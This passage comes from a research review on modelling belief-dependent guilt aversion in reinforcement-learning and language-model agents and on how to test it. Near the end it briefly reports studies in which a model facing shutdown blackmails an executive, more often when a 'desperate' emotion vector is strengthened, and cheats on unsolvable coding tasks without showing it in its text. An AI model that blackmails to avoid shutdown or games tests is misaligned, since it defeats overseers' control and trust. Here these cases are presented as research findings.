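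The comparison with inequity aversion depends on how strong the two penalties are. In a one-shot game with the grid's payoffs (4, 3, 2 and 0), an inequity-averse hunter's break-even point depends on how much it dislikes being ahead and being behind. The first row is a selfish hunter:

| Weight on being ahead | Weight on being behind | Required chance that the partner hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
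| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.83 |

When one hunter takes a hare while the partner waits for the stag, the hare hunter ends up 3 ahead, so a dislike of being ahead encourages stag hunting and a dislike of being behind discourages it. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the weights they gave these two dislikes. If the weights were close to 1 and the guilt sensitivity was again 200, the guilt-averse agents may have learned faster only because their penalty was so much larger.

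The grid also adds a race between hare hunters, because the episode ends as soon as one agent reaches a hare. Two hare hunters receive 2 each only if they arrive at the same time. Otherwise the first gets 3 and the other gets nothing. ToMAGA uses the payoff of 2 each to estimate what its partner expects, so its estimate is wrong whenever one hare hunter is likely to arrive first.

### The Island

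The Island is a 10 × 10 grid with a beast and some treasures. Collecting a treasure gives an agent a reward of 10, and killing the beast brings a reward of 300. Attacking the beast together is faster, and it is also safer because the beast can fight back and kill an agent.

Nguyen and colleagues started with Exploration via Decision-Theoretic Influence (EDTI), a method by Wang and co-authors that gives agents extra rewards for exploring where they can influence each other. They compared ordinary EDTI agents with EDTI agents with added theory of mind and guilt. In one version, they fixed the beast in one corner and the treasures in the opposite one. Both kinds collected treasures first and found the beast later, but the agents with guilt learned sooner to attack it together.

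Maps of where the agents went also differed. One of the ordinary EDTI agents found and attacked the beast before the other, while the two agents with guilt divided their time more evenly. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because the agents try to match each other's expectations. But the maps would look the same if the agents had learned to attack together for any other reason.

The agents with guilt also did better when the beast moved and in a version with four agents. This suggests the method isn't limited to two players or very simple games. But the researchers added beliefs and guilt at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

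The labels may explain some of the improvement. One attack is enough for an agent to be labelled cooperative, so an agent that never attacked may receive a guilt penalty, which encourages it fairly directly to attack. The ordinary EDTI agents get no such signal. A fairer comparison would give them a small bonus for attacking at least once.

### How much the results establish

Nguyen and colleagues report no statistical tests and don't say how many random seeds they used for any of these experiments. A random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the agent's first moves. Seeds matter particularly in the Stag Hunt, where a small early difference can lead agents to settle on either stag or hares. If two equally good methods each reach cooperation in 60% of runs and a researcher runs each once, there is a 24% chance that the first succeeds and the second fails.

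All the results favour ToMAGA, across several games, which makes it less likely that the whole pattern is luck. A very strong guilt penalty plausibly helps these agents cooperate. The evidence that updating the first-order belief helps is weaker, because it comes from the one-shot game and the grid, where the comparison agent's fixed belief is unknown.

### A guilt weight taken from people

Mehta and Shah tried to avoid choosing the strength of the penalty by hand. They used data from 40 people studied in a brain scanner for *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely results. Sometimes they chose only for themselves, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner appeared to choose for both. Every two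 trials, participants rated their happiness.

Mehta and Shah estimated how much each type of result changed these ratings. They defined the guilt weight as the extra drop in happiness when a partner's bad result followed the participant's own choice rather than the partner's. This gave 1.118. They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, with a penalty equal to the weight times the partner's shortfall, and compared four weights:

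| Guilt weight | How often agents chose the safe payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% |

The agents with the human weight came closest to the human rate, missing it by 2.5 percentage points, while agents with a weight of 1 missed it by 8.6. Mehta and Shah conclude that the scale of human guilt can replace some hand-tuning.

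The estimated guilt weight is too uncertain to support this. Its standard error is 7.39, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to 16. A negative weight would reward an agent for its partner's bad luck. At a weight of 16, a typical lottery in this task would cause the decider about 120 units of guilt on average, so the agent would almost always choose the safe payment. The estimate happened to fall in the range where the agents' behaviour resembles people's.

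Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the weight isn't statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty. But even a precise estimate of the weight would be in the wrong units. The estimate is in points on a 0-to-100 happiness scale per bad result, while the agents use it as the number of units of payoff they lose per unit of shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11.

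The agents' results are also uncertain, because Mehta and Shah trained each condition with only one seed. They tested the trained agents on 1,000 episodes, which measures one pair's behaviour precisely but doesn't show how much another pair trained with the same weight would differ. The increase of 6.1 points between weights of 1 and 1.118 is in line with the increase between 0.5 and 1, so it could be real, but it would take several more seeds to find out.

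The rate at which people chose the safe payment may also have little to do with guilt. Gädeke and colleagues found that participants in the scanner chose the lottery about as often for themselves alone as for themselves and a partner (*p* = 0.82), so they seem to have chosen the safe payment mostly because of their own attitude to risk. A separate group outside the scanner chose the lottery slightly more often for themselves alone. Selfish agents rarely chose the safe payment, and Mehta and Shah used guilt to close the gap between these agents and humans, but ordinary caution may explain that gap.

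Gädeke and colleagues did find a reliable effect of responsibility on happiness in both groups. Participants felt worse about a partner's low result when they had made the choice themselves. This fits guilt, although the researchers didn't ask participants which emotion they felt. It is evidence that people have the feeling after a choice, but not necessarily that the feeling motivates their choices.

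The agents' penalty measures the partner's shortfall from the lottery's average payout, so it isn't guilt aversion in the economists' sense either. An agent that simply disliked exposing its partner to risk would behave the same way.

### Why cooperation doesn't reveal the motive

Agents with different motives can all hunt stag. If the partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare, a guilt-averse hunter with both beliefs at one half chooses stag when its sensitivity to guilt is above 0.4. An altruistic hunter, which adds a fraction of the partner's payoff to its own, chooses stag when that fraction is above 0.2. A hunter that dislikes earning more than its partner, but not earning less, chooses stag when the weight on that dislike is above one third.

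The trust game of Nihonsugi and colleagues, in which B can give up 260 yen to raise A's payment by 560, has the same problem if A's expectation stays fixed. When A is certain that B will cooperate, B does so if its guilt aversion, its inequity aversion or the value it places on A's money relative to its own is above about 0.46, so B's choice in this one situation can't show which motive it has.

van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated the motives in people by changing the payoffs and keeping the expectation fixed. Their 57 participants played the trustee in a trust game. The investor could send up to ten tokens and believed that the experimenters would multiply them by four. Only the trustee knew that the real multiplier could be two, four or six. If the investor sent all ten, the motives predict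 these returns:

| Real multiplier | Tokens the trustee holds | Guilt aversion | Inequity aversion | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

Guilt aversion and inequity aversion lead to the same return only at the multiplier that the investor expects. Van Baar and colleagues classified 24 participants as inequity averse, 5 as guilt averse and 7 as greedy. The other 21 were "moral opportunists", who split the money evenly when there was little of it but returned only what the investor expected when there was a lot.

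This design helps rule out inequity aversion, but an artificial agent could pass it without any beliefs about what the investor believes. A trustee that always returned twice the investment would return 20 tokens every time and look perfectly guilt averse. To detect such a rule, the experimenter has to change the investor's expectation.

### Changing only what the partner expects

This test can use the payoffs of the same yen game. After A goes in, B learns whether A puts the chance of cooperation at 0.2 or 0.8. Everything else stays the same.

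The experimenter should then repeat the test, changing only A's payoff, which is now 780 yen whatever B does. A still expects B to cooperate with the same probability but can't lose money if B doesn't. This separates a B who wants to avoid letting A down from one who only wants to do what A expects. The table gives predictions for a B whose motive is strong enough to affect the choice, with guilt, altruism and inequity aversion each given a weight of 1.

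| B's motive | Original payoffs, as A's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | A always receives 780 yen, same change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Simple guilt | switches from defecting to cooperating | defects both times |
| Altruism | cooperates both times | defects both times |
| Inequity aversion | cooperates both times | defects both times |
| Reciprocity | becomes less willing to cooperate | defects both times |
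| Wish to do what is expected | switches from defecting to cooperating | switches from defecting to cooperating |
| Fixed rule of cooperating | cooperates both times | cooperates both times |
| Selfishness | defects both times | defects both times |

Only simple guilt predicts a switch in the first game but not the second. The experiments by Attanasi and colleagues suggest that many people would switch in both, so an agent that passes this test could still differ from humans.

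Testing B at only two values of A's belief, such as 0.2 and 0.8, isn't enough, because an agent with a guilt sensitivity of 3 would cooperate at both and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 would defect at both. Under simple guilt, B should switch from defecting to cooperating when the belief reaches about 0.46 divided by the sensitivity. The experimenter can vary A's belief in small steps and check whether the switch moves as predicted when the sensitivity changes.

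The Stag Hunt is less suitable because an agent that knows its partner is hunting stag does best by hunting stag too, whatever the partner expects. The partner's expectation affects the choice only if the partner might take a hare. If the agent knows the partner will take a hare, it should switch to stag once its first-order belief exceeds 2 divided by its guilt sensitivity.

### Controls and signs of failure

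The experimenter has to change the partner's expectation without changing anything else that might affect the agent. Several controls help with this:

- The encounter should be the last one, so that a disappointed partner can't retaliate.
- The experimenter should assign expectations at random, so that partners who expect more haven't also been more generous.
- In some trials, the agent should see an irrelevant number between 0 and 1 in place of the expectation. If its behaviour follows that number too, it hasn't learned what an expectation is.
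- The test should include partners and payoffs that the agent didn't see in training, so that it can't simply have memorised the right responses.

How the agent learns of the partner's expectation also affects what the test shows. If the experimenter writes a new value directly into the agent's first-order belief, the test shows whether the agent acts on that belief. If the experimenter instead changes what the partner has been told and lets the agent observe this, the test also shows whether the agent can work out the partner's expectation. An agent that passes the first version could fail the second because it can't work out that expectation.

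ToMAGA would probably fail both tests. Only its own past behaviour changes its first-order belief, and its beliefs aren't an input to the policy that chooses its actions. If an experimenter changed the stored belief of a trained ToMAGA agent, its next choice would stay the same, and only further training could change it. Training uses a guilt-averse reward, but the agent may just learn a habit of hunting stag.

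A designer could correct this by giving the policy the current first-order belief as an input and training the agent with partners whose expectations vary. The agent could then learn to hunt stag when its partner expects it to and take a hare otherwise.

To find out whether guilt also helps, researchers should compare agents with and without the guilt penalty, and with and without belief updating, in the same game. Two further agents would show whether the beliefs contribute anything. One would receive a fixed penalty for uncooperative behaviour, equal on average to the guilt penalty. The other would calculate guilt from beliefs about a different, randomly chosen partner. If either learned as well as the guilt-averse agent, the benefit would come from the size of the penalty and not from knowing what the partner expected.

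Each comparison needs many random seeds and should include selfish partners. ToMAGA mostly trained and played with copies of itself, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether other agents could exploit it.

### Other learning agents with social emotions

*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) and *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) use "guilt" to mean a dislike of earning more than others. Agents with this motive wouldn't be affected if only their partner's expectation changed.

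Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi adjust inequity aversion for how much each agent has influenced the current situation. Their agent predicts what the situation would look like with and without another agent's last action. It turns the difference into a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the other agent's reward by that number before comparing the reward with its own. If both have earned 10 but the other's influence is 0.5, the agent acts as though it were 5 ahead and takes a penalty, so it oddly acts as though it were more responsible for those who have contributed less.

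The method did improve performance. In Cleanup, agents have to clean a river so apples will grow, and in Harvest they have to leave enough apples for more to grow back. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi report total rewards 54% higher than with ordinary inequity aversion in Cleanup and 39% higher in Harvest. A social penalty can evidently improve performance even if the agent doesn't represent anyone's expectations.

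Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Their agent learns which events are rewarding for itself, uses this to estimate how well others are doing, and can then apply inequity aversion or altruism to those estimates. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much.

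These agents would also fail the test, but one version has something close to a missing part of guilt, which is an expected payoff to compare with what the partner later gets. It estimates how much reward it would still expect to earn in the other agent's position. However, this estimate is the agent's own forecast, so it would not change if someone falsely promised the partner help, even though the partner would then expect more.

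Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built agents that try to keep their own internal state healthy. Some could observe a partner's state, while others also had their own state worsen when the partner's did. In three simple environments, only the second kind helped. Knowing about a partner's distress wasn't enough without a reason to care, just as a first-order belief has no effect on an agent whose guilt sensitivity is zero. But this motive depends on the partner's distress, so an agent should give two equally badly off partners the same help even if only one of them expected it.

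*ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to putting expectations in an agent's reward, because it rewards the agent for doing what its neighbours predict. Ideally, the reward would use each neighbour's own predictions, but an agent that learns separately can't see them, so it applies its own prediction model to the part of the scene that both can observe. In a navigation task with three agents, one version of this reward raised the average score from 139 to 156, but the standard errors were about 14 and 5, so the difference could be due to chance.

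If this agent had access to the neighbour's real predictions, it would respond when they changed. It would do so even when the neighbour had nothing to lose, so it would behave like the agent in the table that wants to do what others expect. In the version that Ma and colleagues trained for separate learners, the agent would respond to a change only if its own model produced the same change. If the neighbour privately heard that the agent was going elsewhere, the agent would carry on as before despite the neighbour's new expectation.

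## Building belief-dependent guilt into language-model agents

ToMAGA learns what its partner expects only from its own past moves. An agent built on a large language model can also learn this from text. A partner can write "I'm counting on you" or mention a promise, and the model has probably been trained on enough text about tipping to predict what taxi drivers in most cities hope for. The agent could therefore form a first-order belief before anyone has moved.

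The guilt penalty is harder to add. In the Stag Hunt, every outcome has a numerical payoff, and the designer subtracts guilt from it. An agent that drafts a report for a colleague may receive no reward, which leaves nothing to subtract from. Someone also has to decide how much a late report harms the colleague before anyone can calculate how much the agent has let the colleague down.

Researchers can ask a language model what it believes or infer its beliefs from its choices, and the two methods may give different results. For example, a model can write that its partner expects cooperation and then choose as if that expectation made no difference.

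### Estimating what the other player expects

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) inferred beliefs from choices. They compared 2,099 language-model agents with 251 people in two games against computer opponents.

In the inspection game, the participant plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking is the better choice if the employer does not inspect, and working is better if the employer does. The game lasted 150 rounds, and the employer was played by a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. Some agents had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

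| Player | Average payoff (0 to 1) | With a prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about as well as people. But the gain from predicting doesn't show that the predictions were good. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, and Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though it predicted worse than chance. Without the request to predict, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and almost never changed its choice, so the request may have helped mainly by getting it to vary its choices.

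Sohail and colleagues then fitted several models of reasoning to the choices. A model in which players consider how their own moves change what the opponent expects best described people, GPT-5 and the prompted versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Sohail and colleagues call this a second-order belief, but it corresponds to the first-order belief that guilt requires. The fit was imperfect for GPT-5, which switched between working and shirking in 53% of rounds, compared with the 43% the model predicted.

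The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one step further than its opponent, while people clearly did so only against the simplest one. However, people had three seconds per move and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models received the record as text. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the rounds from the depth comparison because those rounds gave no clear estimate of the player's depth.

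### Winning without a good estimate

Players can win such games without knowing how strongly an opponent expects something. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measures this knowledge separately from winning, using a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins by choosing the same place as the opponent, and the hider wins by choosing the other one. Some opponents are the *k*-ToM programs of Devaine and colleagues, so the researchers can look up what the opponent expects and compare it with the model's answer.

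GPT-5.4 used the record of earlier rounds to estimate how likely the opponent thought each of its possible moves was. Over 216 decisions, its mean squared error was 0.027, or a typical error of about 16 percentage points. Always answering 50% would have given a smaller typical error, 11 points, because the opponents' beliefs usually stayed close to one half. Expectations probably vary more in a trust game, so a constant guess would do worse there.

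When Xie and colleagues gave the model the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the opponent's next move to within 0.001 in 96% of 54 test cases. It had more trouble inferring the type of opponent from its moves alone.

GPT-5.4 also chose well when it had the right belief. In another test with 54 decisions, it picked the best action 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 96% when it was given the true figure. It chose worse with beliefs shuffled between decisions than with the true ones, so the content of the belief mattered. The task was simple, though, because "do what the opponent doesn't expect" is a sufficient rule for both roles.

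That rule uses only whether the belief is above or below 50%, but guilt depends on how strong the belief is. An agent could play hide-and-seek very well and still be unable to distinguish a partner who was 55% sure it would help from one who was 95% sure.

### Acting on beliefs about the other player

Two studies of bargaining and trust come closer to situations where guilt might matter. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents built on the same language model play an ultimatum game. One proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection the proposer can try again, but both get nothing if they haven't agreed after five rounds.

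The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and varied how it reasoned before acting. They prompted some agents to reason about their own beliefs, desires and intentions ("zero-order"), some about the other player's ("first-order"), and some about both. For comparison, other agents thought "step by step" or gave no reasoning. Six models played 2,700 games in all.

Yadav and colleagues measured how far each agent deviated from the share they expected its assigned character to seek, such as at least $7 for a greedy proposer. Asking agents about the other player brought opening proposals 16 cents closer to that share than asking for step-by-step reasoning did, but asking for no reasoning brought them 14 cents closer. Asking about both players seemed to help responders decide which offers to accept, but that effect was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for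 similarity between repeated runs. The assigned characters had much larger and more reliable effects.

This is weak evidence that thinking about another mind changes what these agents do. It says even less about guilt, because no prompt asked directly what the other player expected from the agent. Some agents' stated reasoning didn't match their actions either. A small Llama model, told to be selfless, reasoned its way to an even split and then proposed keeping $8. (Its instructions also told it to maximise its own share, which can't have helped.)

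Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, used a trust game in which both players start with 12 points. The sender sends some or all of theirs, the experimenters triple the amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. They questioned three chatbots between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe older models. The table shows the share of their points that receivers returned in the one-shot game.

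| Receiver | No instructions | Told to be selfish | Told to be unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 7% | 50% |
| Bard | 27% | 17% | 37% |
| Claude | 23% | 0% | 38% |
| People | 17% | 18% | 20% |

Nobody instructed the people. The last two columns show those who had given little or much in a separate dictator game.

The chatbots were generous by default, and a single word changed their behaviour by far more than stingy and generous people differ. They responded much less to their partners than people did. In repeated games, when a human sender raised the share sent by ten percentage points, the human receiver returned about three points more. Claude returned one point more and Bard 0.3. When a die roll could end the game early, Bard instead returned 1.5 points less.

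A guilt-averse receiver should respond to a larger transfer, since someone who sends more probably expects more back. A receiver who simply repays kindness would respond too, so the human pattern doesn't prove guilt, but its absence in the chatbots suggests that they weren't tracking the sender's expectations. The experiment may have made this difficult because each chatbot played against itself, producing several games in one answer, and so had no separate partner whose expectations it had to work out.

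Newer models do respond to their partners. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with scripted partners. They varied the partner's reputation, its strategy, and the facial expression it showed after each round. Partners with cooperative expressions looked regretful after exploiting the player and happy after mutual cooperation, while those with competitive expressions did the reverse. Across three models from 2024 and early 2025 and a human comparison group, players cooperated in 55% of rounds when the partner's expressions were cooperative and 44% when they were competitive.

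Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 relied more on strategy and reputation and used the faces more selectively. In the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate, some of these newer models kept cooperating and others systematically defected. The last round resembles the taxi ride, so it would be a good place to look for guilt. But de Melo and colleagues didn't vary what the partner expected, and a model that cooperates to the end may be following a fixed rule.

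### Fairness that ignores expectations

Inequity aversion is easier to measure than guilt because the experimenter only needs to know the payoffs. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for ten openly available models in a dictator game. The utility function subtracts the gap between the two players' shares, multiplied by one weight when the model has more than the other player and another when it has less.

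For eight of the ten models, the weight on having more was between about 1.5 and 3.7. Cook and colleagues compare this with a human figure of about 0.4. Llama 4 Maverick's weight was about 0.2, and Gemma 3 always kept everything, so the researchers couldn't estimate a weight for it. The exact values for the other eight matter less than they seem to, because any weight above one half already makes an even split the best choice, as with the trustee of Hula and colleagues. Whether a model's estimate is 1.5 or 3.7 depends on its occasional uneven offers.

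The preference also depended on how the prompt described the game, even though the money was the same each time. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when it advised player A. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and about 44% when the prompt described two players and told it to be player A.

These estimates don't measure guilt in the economists' sense, but they show how a test for it could go wrong. In the yen game of Nihonsugi and colleagues, a player who puts a weight above about 0.46 on not having more than the other player cooperates whatever the other player expects. Models with weights like these would probably cooperate every time, so changing the partner's expectation wouldn't show whether they are averse to guilt. A better test would use payoffs where fairness alone doesn't determine the choice, as with the hidden multipliers of van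 Baar and colleagues.

### What remains unmeasured

We know of no direct test of guilt aversion in language models, though trust-game studies have measured related behaviour. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) presents a method for estimating how far a model tends to repay trust, and *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. These measures alone don't identify guilt aversion, because an agent could also repay trust out of generosity, fairness or habit.

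Estimating a language model's guilt sensitivity, or telling whether it has any, requires the test described earlier, which changes only what the partner expects. It is also unclear how well models estimate a cooperative partner's expectations, because Sohail and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used opponents who were trying to win.

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally. They had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave a direction in the model's activity, called a vector. The "guilty" vector makes words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely. As a test, they used a message from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday and gone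 to a party.

The guilt in that message belongs to the user. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and don't by themselves encode whose emotion it is. Guilt aversion also requires the agent to connect the feeling with its own choice and with what a particular partner expected.

Some of these vectors affect behaviour. In one scenario, the model learns that a company executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the starting rate of blackmail as 22%. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. These results don't show that guilt also changes the model's choices, and even a guilt vector with a strong effect might only make the model more cautious with everyone.

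In the same work, Sofroniew and colleagues changed the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, kept the rest of the wording almost the same, and checked how the emotion vectors responded. Researchers could similarly raise a partner's stated expectation from 10% to 90% and see whether the "guilty" vector becomes more active before the model chooses. They could then weaken the vector and see whether the expectation still affects the choice.

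### Describing guilt in the prompt

The simplest way to make an agent guilt averse is to instruct it to be. This needs no training and works with models the designer can't modify. Ou and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues both found that an instruction about character can change how a model divides money. Cook and colleagues found that personas had a more limited effect, but their personas were biographies of fictional people, such as a warm-hearted secretary, not instructions about what to value.

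An instruction to "feel guilty about letting your partner down" doesn't specify how strong the guilt should be, and a model might respond by cooperating with everyone. A more precise prompt for the yen game would tell the model to count each yen of the partner's shortfall as a loss of one yen to itself. If the partner puts the chance of cooperation at 80%, defecting is then worth 910 − 448 = 462, less than the 650 from cooperating. At 20%, defecting is worth 910 − 112 = 798, so the agent should defect. Models may or may not follow such a rule reliably, given how much Mistral's offers changed with the wording.

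### Calculating guilt outside the model

A designer can instead leave the calculation to an ordinary program and use the language model mainly as a reader:

1. The language model reads the conversation and estimates what the partner expects.
2. It estimates what the partner would receive after each available action, unless a payoff table already gives this.
3. The program calculates the let-down for each action, multiplies it by the guilt sensitivity and subtracts the result from the agent's own payoff.
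4. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

A change in the belief can then change the next choice, which isn't true of a trained ToMAGA agent. The designer can also see the estimate and the guilt sensitivity, and stop the penalty from growing when a partner expects something unreasonable.

The best support for this design is GPT-5.4's improvement from 67% to 96% when it received the opponent's true belief. Xie and colleagues didn't use a guilt penalty, but the result suggests that a separate belief can guide a model's choices if the belief is accurate. Their other results show why accuracy is the hard part. With a guilt sensitivity of 1, the agent in the yen game should cooperate whenever the partner's belief is above about 46%. If the partner's belief were 60% but the agent estimated it at 44%, the agent would defect by mistake.

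The module could estimate partners' expectations much better from what they write than from their moves. But partners can easily exaggerate in writing, so the module would have to treat a statement such as "I was sure you'd help" as evidence about an expectation and weigh it against earlier promises and what is customary.

### Training on a guilt-adjusted reward

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, could make guilt part of the model's ordinary behaviour. The designer would have the model play many games, subtract guilt from its payoffs and train it on the adjusted payoffs, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with a program that had no earlier training. After training, the agent wouldn't need special instructions or a separate calculation.

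Xie and colleagues' training experiments had no guilt term, but they suggest what might go wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves in hide-and-seek. Before training, it lost to one of these opponents by an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it won by 2.3 points as seeker and lost by 1.2 as hider. Yet when a similarly trained version was asked what the opponent expected, its answers were still less accurate than a constant guess. This remained true even after training directly on the opponents' beliefs, although the researchers checked this on only six matches.

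Reinforcement learning gave similarly narrow results. One trained model scored more than 33 in both roles against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. It scored about 1 against a *k*-ToM opponent and lost to GPT-5.4. A model trained with a guilt penalty could also learn a habit that suits its training partners but doesn't depend on what a new partner expects.

Xie and colleagues trained two versions of the Qwen model to predict an opponent's moves. One always received a description of the opponent, while the other received it only half the time. When neither had the description, the second version's error was 32% lower, though it did worse against the simplest *k*-ToM opponent. For guilt, a designer could similarly mix games in which partners state their expectations with games in which the agent must infer them. The expectations should also vary while the payoffs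 stay the same, since otherwise training would not teach the model that expectations matter.

### Saying sorry and choosing differently

Language models often apologise after a mistake, as Sofroniew and colleagues note, but guilt aversion affects the choice that comes before any apology. Suppose an agent in the yen game always takes the 910 yen, then writes a longer apology if its partner had expected cooperation. Its apology responds to the expectation, but its guilt sensitivity is zero. An agent fits the economists' definition much better if it cooperates with a partner who expects cooperation and defects against one who doubts it, even if it never mentions guilt.

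Calm wording is also poor evidence that nothing like an emotion affected a model's choice. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, but its text showed no clear sign of desperation.

There is also some reason not to reward expressions of guilt. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers added emotions to descriptions of an act without changing the act. Negative emotions generally made models judge the act less acceptable, but remorse made them judge it more acceptable. If a language model graded the agent's behaviour during training, the agent might learn that sounding sorry earns a better grade than keeping its word.

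The test that changes only the partner's expectation works for language models with a few additions. Each trial should be a separate conversation, so the model can't see that only the expectation changes. The game should also look unfamiliar. Cook and colleagues found that models recognise well-known games and refer to the research on them, so a model might repeat what people did in a published trust game.

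A language model can also treat a stated expectation as an instruction, because developers train it to do what users ask and "I expect you to cooperate" sounds like a request. The version of the test in which the partner receives 780 yen whatever happens helps distinguish obedience from guilt, because the partner can't be let down. An agent that still cooperates in this version, but only when the partner expects it to, is probably being obedient.
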